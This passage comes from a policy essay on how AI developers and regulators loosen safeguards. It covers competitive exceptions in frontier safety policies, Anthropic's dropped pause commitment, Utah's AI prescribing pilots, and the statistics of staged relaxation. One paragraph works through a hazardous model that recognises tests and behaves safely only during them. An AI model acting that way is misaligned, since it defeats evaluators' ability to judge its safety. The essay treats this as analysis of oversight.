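OpenAI's conditions would slow this process but might not stop it. Alder is still more protective than the third company, so it meets the fourth condition if it compares itself with the laxest firm. It could also meet the third condition each time if it judged each cut separately, even though ten cuts that each raised the overall risk by 3% would together raise it by 34%. Public acknowledgement helps regulators see what is happening, but it also gives Birch the evidence it needs to use its own exception.

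A few additions would make the slide much less likely. Companies could measure the total effect of all their adjustments from a fixed date, as OpenAI already does when it compares a model with the tools of 2021. They could refuse to count a rival's use of a similar exception as a reason to use their own. A minimum level of protection that did not depend on competitors would limit the damage, and Anthropic's promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections sets one for known chemical and biological weapons. Each adjustment could also expire after, say, six months unless somebody outside the company confirmed that the rival was still lax.

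### Anthropic's case for dropping the pause

Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to study the most advanced models and influence the rest of the industry. When it published version 3.0 of its safety policy, it said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

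Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, adds that the company could not realistically meet the old requirements. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cites RAND's view that the highest of RAND's five security levels is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to meet them, but it thought that would defeat their purpose.

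Karnofsky also does not think a pause would have persuaded others to stop. Because the tests were so ambiguous, he thought Anthropic would have looked alarmist and its competitors would have found it easier to raise money and hire staff. He does not rule out a pause in the future, but he doubts that anyone can specify the right conditions in advance.

Anthropic's staff knew that declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could force the company to stop work. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards would be ready in time, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

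The expected-loss test shows why this pressure grows with the cost of the response. Suppose treating a dangerous model as safe would cause a loss of 20, and safeguards costing 1 would prevent it. A company should then apply the safeguards if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 5%. If the required response is a pause that costs 15, the threshold rises to 75%. The same ambiguous test results can therefore justify a filter but not a pause. A company that counts its own losses more heavily than the public's will want even more evidence of danger before acting.

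An episode in November 2026 fits Karnofsky's argument. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Anthropic thus declared the threshold crossed before it had to. Its policy no longer required a pause, whereas a similar finding under the old policy might have stopped the company's work.

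This is only weak evidence that the rewrite made Anthropic more candid, because the announcement appeared in a share prospectus, and companies have legal reasons to disclose important risks to investors. The critics can also cite the episode, since Anthropic crossed a threshold it considers dangerous and had no general duty to stop.

### What the critics object to

Many people had understood the old policy as a firm promise. Some critics report that Anthropic employees had described it to them as binding, and say that people chose jobs partly on that basis. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression, although he never saw a unilateral pause as a main goal of such policies. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that loosening a commitment is wrong in itself.

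That is a fair way to judge most rules, including the biosafety rules. But a commitment to pause is useful mainly because it is hard to abandon when keeping it would hurt the company. If everyone expects the company to reconsider at that point, neither rivals nor employees can rely on the commitment. Karnofsky preferred to change the policy before Anthropic had to use its exception, which reduces this problem only slightly. He had been pushing for the change for about a year, so the old commitment did slow it somewhat, but Anthropic changed the policy before the commitment was tested.

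Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. If Anthropic had broken a promise to pause, it would have attracted public attention and perhaps a response from regulators. It will probably attract less if it acknowledges a high risk in a report and defends the release. Eleven other companies have adopted safety frameworks since 2023, many of them modeled on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund also fear that some might copy the weaker commitments without adding the new reports.

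Those reports are the main thing Anthropic offered in exchange. They cover some models that it uses only internally, and they must explain why the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic thinks the industry is creating a high risk, and it defends its own work partly by saying that its contribution is small, it must also describe its competitors' safeguards and its own efforts to get regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the report, but nobody outside the company has to agree. The rewrite reduced the temptation to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, but Anthropic still has a reason to understate its contribution to the risk, since a small contribution makes it easier to continue.

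Anthropic also judges its own progress towards the public goals that replaced the stricter requirements. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company completed one of these goals almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared the system's results with those from outsiders who were offered rewards for finding them. This suggests that a non-binding goal can produce real work, although Anthropic chose the goal and the comparison as well as judging the result.

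Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, disputes the premise that a careful company has to stay in front. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the company's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which its good practices help it attract staff and customers until other companies copy them. Amodei admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead also speeds up the field and that the strategy works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence too, while even Anthropic's standards remain "woefully inadequate". Other critics add that a developer is careful only because of what it does, so it may stop being the careful alternative if it keeps up with reckless competitors.

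Distrust of Anthropic has spread well beyond people who follow its policy closely. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement in November 2026 declaring Anthropic unsafe. The organisers cited Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signers included safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster. The signatures are good evidence of lost trust but don't show whether the old policy would have made anyone safer.

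Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway, and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They seem right that an empty promise is worth little. But Anthropic could have been honest about its exception and still kept strict safeguards as the default, making a public case each time it wanted to depart from them. Karnofsky objects that using the exception would have alarmed nobody and taught other companies that commitments are easy to discard. That may be true, but dropping the commitment carries much the same risk.

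### A voluntary delay in November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next training run by at least six weeks, or longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. The company was moving more than 100 people from its model-building teams to safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had already moved. It would also try out a 14-day version of the waiting period it had proposed to Congress. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general releases, while Nolan reports the delay in training. The difference matters because a company that holds back only a release can still use the model internally.

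Together with OpenAI's pauses in August, this shows that a leading developer can slow down for some weeks without an agreement. Anthropic's shares even rose about 7% when the market opened, although a single day's price could reflect many things. This is consistent with Karnofsky's main claim, which was about pauses long enough to build defences against hostile states. But it suggests that Anthropic could have kept a commitment to short, fixed delays at its thresholds, even if an open-ended one was unrealistic.

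### Matching stricter rivals, outside review and law

Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it would reduce risk significantly more than Anthropic's own and would cost Anthropic no more than it costs the competitor. Unlike an exception for lax rivals, this lets the strictest company influence the others. The promise works best for inexpensive measures, such as better jailbreak filters, because Anthropic does not promise to delay a model while it catches up.

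Whether matching works also depends on what rivals want. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies to prisoners who would each gain by betraying the other but would both do better if they cooperated. Karnofsky rejects the comparison because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat any pause as an opportunity. In the two-firm example, a firm that counted only a quarter of the harm would bear a total of 3.25 if both firms had safeguards and 2.5 if neither did. It would not want a mutual agreement, so a promise to match its safeguards would achieve nothing.

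Outside review could supply the information that these promises require. An evaluator with access to several companies could check whether a rival's safeguards are weaker without revealing the details to its competitors. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's, and METR has published a critical review of one of Anthropic's risk reports. But Anthropic's policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so the board may approve it before they finish. A review that could justify a competitive exception should come before the decision, and the reviewer should be able to reject the company's account of its rivals.

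Even a good reviewer cannot make a careless competitor adopt safeguards, so the remaining remedy is law. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept this in principle. In June 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI argued that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules, not "private companies acting alone". Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development. A sceptic quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down. Since then, Anthropic has proposed legislation and delayed its own training, which weakens that doubt. Williams and Freund had argued in March that Anthropic's own reasoning required it to push harder for regulation.

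A law that applied the same minimum safeguards to every leading developer would remove much of the reason for competitive exceptions. A more modest law would require a company that loosens its safety plan because of a rival to give advance notice, evidence about that rival, and an end date for the exception. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and to leave companies liable for harm they carelessly cause.

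The American government has shown that it can hold back individual models. In 2026, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its own, as Fortune (2026) reported. The government did this with few published rules, so companies could not easily predict what it would require of them or their rivals.

National law also leaves foreign competitors free to continue. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. This applies the argument about careless companies to countries. In a joint slowdown, each side would need a way to check that the other had slowed. In July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies said in a signed letter that the world lacked the tools to do this across the industry. Until such tools exist, a legislature can bind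 the companies in its jurisdiction, but it will face the same pressure to make exceptions because of rivals abroad.

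## Loosening safeguards in stages as a safety record builds up

A record of safe use is evidence that a company's AI system is safe, and a regulator can relax a rule in steps as that record grows. A rival's carelessness is not evidence of this, though it may give the company a reason to relax its safeguards. Utah is trying the stepwise approach with AI systems that prescribe medicines.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

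On 5 October 2026 a start-up called Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults in Utah. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, gives the starting price as $4.99 a month. Patients upload photographs of their faces and answer questions about their health. The AI can choose only from a list of approved treatments that go on the skin, and it doesn't handle severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of supervision:

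| Patients | What a doctor checks |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before the patient gets it |
| Next 500 | Every prescription, in daily reviews after the AI has issued it |
| Everyone after that | A weekly sample |

During the first stage, a doctor can catch a mistake before it reaches anyone. During the second, a patient might use the wrong cream for a day or so, which is usually a small and reversible harm. Neither ASCO AI in Oncology nor KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* mentions a limit on errors that would stop the AI from advancing. Without such a limit, the pilot could move on just because it had reached its hundredth patient.

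An earlier Utah pilot has a similar gap. In it, Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires doctors to approve renewals in advance for the first 250 patients and review them afterwards for the next 1,000. After that, doctors check 5% to 10% each month. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks.

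In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused because doctors were still approving every prescription renewal, and it promised in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the AI would have to show consistent safety before the next stage. About three months after launch, the pilot was still in its first stage and nobody had reported a serious incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state's slides for the licensing board, *Healthcare AI*, report that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is a sensible benchmark, since no AI could agree with every doctor when doctors disagree among themselves. The state also tightened the rules without stopping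 the pilot by taking one drug off the permitted list.

Utah may find it harder to tighten the rules for Nolla than for Doctronic. Under Doctronic's agreement, the director of the state's AI office can amend the safety plan in writing, and either side can end the pilot at any time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla, requires all parties to sign an amendment. The state therefore appears to need the company's consent to make the plan stricter.

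### What a clean record proves

Suppose doctors find no serious errors among Nolla's first 100 patients. The *rule of three*, the 3/*n* limit used earlier for harmless gene clones and shuttle flights, applies here too. If the AI makes a serious error with probability *p* for each patient, the chance of no serious errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*.

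After 100 cases without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%. Another 500 clean cases in the second stage would lower that upper limit to 0.6% on their own, or to 0.5% when combined with the first 100. An AI that made a serious error with one patient in 100 would have a 37% chance of getting through the first stage without one. A single serious error among the first 100 patients would raise the limit to about 4.7%, and doctors would need to see nearly 60 more patients without another error to bring it back to 3%.

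These figures assume that doctors notice every serious error. A doctor who reads one sensible recommendation after another may stop looking closely, and if she notices only half of the serious errors, the limit after 100 clean cases is 6%. Someone also has to decide which errors are serious. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases, so even a good first stage might include three or four disagreements. Doctronic rates each disagreement on a published scale of medical risk, and by the time of the state's update none had scored above "minor-to-moderate".

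Sampling gives much weaker protection against a new fault. If a fault makes Doctronic's AI issue ten bad renewals in a month, a random 5% sample will miss all ten about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample will miss all ten about 35% of the time.

### When to stop testing

A regulator also needs to know when she has enough evidence to decide. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the *sequential test* for inspecting military supplies. Inspectors weigh the evidence after each item and stop as soon as it is strong enough.

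Suppose a hazardous system causes an incident in 5% of trials and a safe one in 0.5%. The regulator tracks the probability of the record so far if the system is hazardous, divided by the probability of the same record if the system is safe. This ratio starts at 1. Each clean trial multiplies it by 0.95/0.995, or about 0.955, and each incident multiplies it by 0.05/0.005, or 10.

She accepts a 0.1% chance of relaxing the rule for a hazardous system and a 10% chance of staying strict with a safe one. Wald's formulas turn these error rates into two limits for the ratio. She relaxes the rule if the ratio falls to 0.001/0.9, or about 0.0011, and she ends the test and stays strict if it rises to 0.999/0.1, or 9.99. Between those limits she keeps testing.

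| Record so far | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Incident on the first trial | 10 | Stay strict |
| 50 clean trials | 0.099 | Keep testing |
| 50 clean trials, then an incident | 0.99 | Keep testing |
| 147 clean trials | 0.0011 | Relax |
| 197 clean trials and one incident among them | 0.0011 | Relax |

One incident at the start is enough to keep the safeguards strict, while relaxing them takes 147 clean trials in a row. This is because an incident is much stronger evidence than a clean trial, and because the regulator is more worried about relaxing safeguards wrongly than about keeping them wrongly. After a few clean trials, a single incident no longer ends the test, but it cancels out about 50 clean trials. This allowance matters because even a safe system has a slightly less than even chance of completing 147 trials without an incident.

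To get the same error rates from a fixed-length test, the regulator would need 220 trials with no more than two incidents. The sequential test is quicker for a system with a clean record. It seems too harsh on a minor incident in the first trial, but the regulator could fix that by accepting only a 1% chance of wrongly staying strict. She would then need 150 clean trials instead of 147, and one early incident would no longer decide the result.

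Under the original standard, which allows a 0.1% chance of wrongly relaxing the rule, Nolla's first 100 patients would not be enough, even with a perfect record. If the regulator accepted a 1% chance, she would need only 98 clean trials. A 1% chance may be reasonable for acne cream, though not for a drug that could kill someone. The test also gives little assurance about systems with incident rates between the two she chose. A system that causes incidents in 2% of trials has about a 5% chance of completing 147 clean trials, so she should set the "hazardous" rate close to the lowest rate she would not tolerate.

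### When the record misleads

A safety record is evidence about the version of the system that produced it. NIH could exempt most work with *E. coli* K-12 partly because laboratories went on using the same strain. Doctronic's proposal, by contrast, includes feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, so the AI that renews prescriptions in the third stage may differ from the one that doctors checked in the first. A regulator could run the new version on the old cases and compare its answers with the doctors' decisions. This would show whether the update had brought back errors doctors already knew about, but it might miss new kinds of error. Some advance review should therefore return after any major change.

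The trials may also be less independent than the formulas assume. Suppose 500 cases come from 50 clinics with ten patients each, and outcomes within a clinic have a correlation of 0.2. With the usual correction, the 500 cases count as only about 180 independent ones, and a clean record gives an upper limit of 1.7% instead of 0.6%. Copies of an AI model are even more alike than patients at one clinic, because a flaw in one copy is in all of them.

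New users can make an old record less relevant too. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL he hoped to offer the service from age 13 if the data were good enough, and saw promise in treating urinary infections and influenza. A clean record of treating adults' acne would be only modest evidence about teenagers and almost none about infections. Attackers are a more serious problem because, unlike ordinary patients, they look for cases that a system handles badly. An outside team that tried to misuse Doctronic's AI found potential vulnerabilities, although the state thought its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

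A hazardous AI model might also behave well because it recognises a test. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that it will always be able to argue its models won't commit sabotage, partly because AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". In the sequential test, suppose a hazardous model recognises 80% of the trials and behaves safely in those. Its incident rate in testing falls from 5% to 1%, and the regulator needs about 1,350 clean trials instead of 147 to relax the rule with the same confidence. If the model recognises 90%, its incident rate in testing is 0.5%, the same as a safe model's, and the regulator can't tell the two apart however many clean trials it sees. Evidence from real work is better, especially if the model can't tell which of its actions someone will check.

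The method does not work for catastrophes. To show that the chance of a disaster is below one in a million per use, a regulator would need three million uses without one, and the disaster could happen during those uses. She can count near misses instead. If one near miss in 100 would turn into a disaster, 10,000 uses without a near miss put the chance of disaster below about three in a million. But that estimate depends on the figure of one in 100. Aviation investigators can base such a figure on decades of accidents, but nobody has a comparable record for an AI model that helps someone make a weapon or attacks computer systems on its own.

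### Drugs that reach patients before the proof

Drug regulators have decades of experience with relaxing rules in stages. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted *accelerated approval* to some drugs for serious diseases. The company first shows that the drug affects an indirect measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. It can then sell the drug while it runs further trials to confirm that patients live longer or feel better. As a result, HIV and cancer patients have received some treatments years earlier.

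The further trials often come late. In September 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of them, at least one trial had passed its original completion date, by nearly twelve years in the worst case. In 2024 Ian Liu and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* on 46 cancer approvals more than five years old. Confirmatory trials had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life for only 43% of them, although the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval.

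Withdrawing a drug can also take years after a trial finds that it doesn't work. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large trial found in 2019 that it didn't work, but the manufacturer contested the withdrawal, and the agency did not withdraw its approval until 2023.

The main difference from Utah's pilots is that the FDA relaxes its requirements first and relies on the company to supply the record later, while Utah intends to relax supervision after the AI has built up a record. A company that is already selling a drug gains little by finishing a trial that might end its sales, and patients have less reason to join a trial when they can get the drug without one. The approval also stays in force by default while the trial is late. Waiting for evidence has a quasi-option value only if someone is producing that evidence. In late 2022, Congress gave the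 FDA clearer power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval. In the European Union, by contrast, conditional approvals expire after one year unless they are renewed.

In 2012, Hans-Georg Eichler of the European Medicines Agency, Kenneth Oye and others proposed *adaptive licensing*, in which regulators first license a drug for a limited group of patients, collect data on how those patients do, and widen the licence as uncertainty falls. This limits how many people a bad drug can harm. The approach works only if doctors prescribe within the licence and regulators are willing to narrow it if the results are poor. The history of accelerated approval gives some reason to doubt that regulators would be willing.

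### Fewer restrictions for trusted users

AI companies also relax safeguards for some users before others, an arrangement called *tiered access*. Anthropic lets some trusted users bypass the classifiers that block dangerous biology and chemistry. OpenAI prepared to release Astra after less than a month of work on the possibility that it was a Critical model. It planned to give the model's advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers and then, through a programme called Daybreak Blue, to more people who defend computer systems. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that look riskier than usual.

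Vetting helps because most people who want advanced abilities have good reasons, but its value depends on how much more harm an attacker can do with unrestricted access. Suppose one applicant in 10,000 is malicious, and vetting rejects 95% of malicious applicants and 10% of honest ones. About one accepted user in 180,000 is then malicious, an 18-fold reduction. If unrestricted access makes an attacker ten times as dangerous, the expected harm per user is still lower among vetted users than among ordinary users with restrictions. If it makes an attacker 100 times as dangerous, the expected harm is more than five times higher, and the company would need stricter vetting or a large benefit from the honest users to justify the access. Stolen accounts weaken the protection further, and vetting people does little to stop a model from taking harmful actions on its own.

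OpenAI expected its safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and planned to adjust them to reduce needless interruptions. Its announcement doesn't specify a period of safe use or number of incidents that would trigger wider access. Any such threshold would need to account for how many testers there were and how they were chosen. If 200 testers used Astra for three months without any abuse, the rule of three means that up to 1.5% of similar testers could still abuse it over a similar period. Testers OpenAI picked by hand are also probably more trustworthy than the next few thousand users.

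### Different conditions for tightening and relaxing

If a rule tightens and relaxes at the same threshold, chance alone can make it switch back and forth. Suppose a regulator reviews an AI system after every 100 cases, relaxes supervision if there was at most one incident, and tightens it if there were two or more. If the system's true incident rate stays at 1%, supervision will change at 39% of reviews.

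She could leave a gap between the thresholds, as in the rule for delivery robots, or require a longer record for relaxing than for tightening. The first two columns of figures describe a system with a true rate of 1%:

| Rule, per 100 cases | Reviews that change supervision | Time under relaxed supervision | Chance that one review tightens supervision if the rate rises to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten at two incidents, relax at one or none | 39% | 74% | 81% |
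| Tighten at four, relax at none | 3.5% | 95% | 35% |
| Tighten at two, relax after three reviews in a row with none | 6% | 11% | 81% |

The gap in the second rule stops most of the switching, but it makes the regulator slow to notice real trouble. Under the third rule, she notices trouble as quickly as under the first and rarely switches, but she keeps a system with a 1% rate under strict supervision most of the time, which is a good choice if 1% is too high. A system with a 0.1% rate would spend about 98% of its time under relaxed supervision, so the third rule separates the two systems well.

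Loosening and tightening a rule can require different kinds of evidence as well as different thresholds. A single serious incident, or a credible report of one, should be enough to restore advance review during an investigation, because a short period of unnecessary supervision is usually a small burden. Relaxing the rule should require a long record, a check that reviewers would have noticed problems, and a named official who certifies both. When tightening is more burdensome, as with a pause in training, the restriction needs a limit, such as a deadline for the investigator to either confirm the problem or lift the restriction.

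The condition for relaxing supervision must also be achievable. If Utah wanted to be confident that serious errors affected fewer than one patient in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 patients with no serious errors. A company with 100 new patients a month would take two and a half years to reach that number, but its agreement with the state lasts only twelve months. Utah would have to extend the pilot, accept weaker proof, or relax supervision first for the treatments where an AI error would do the least harm.
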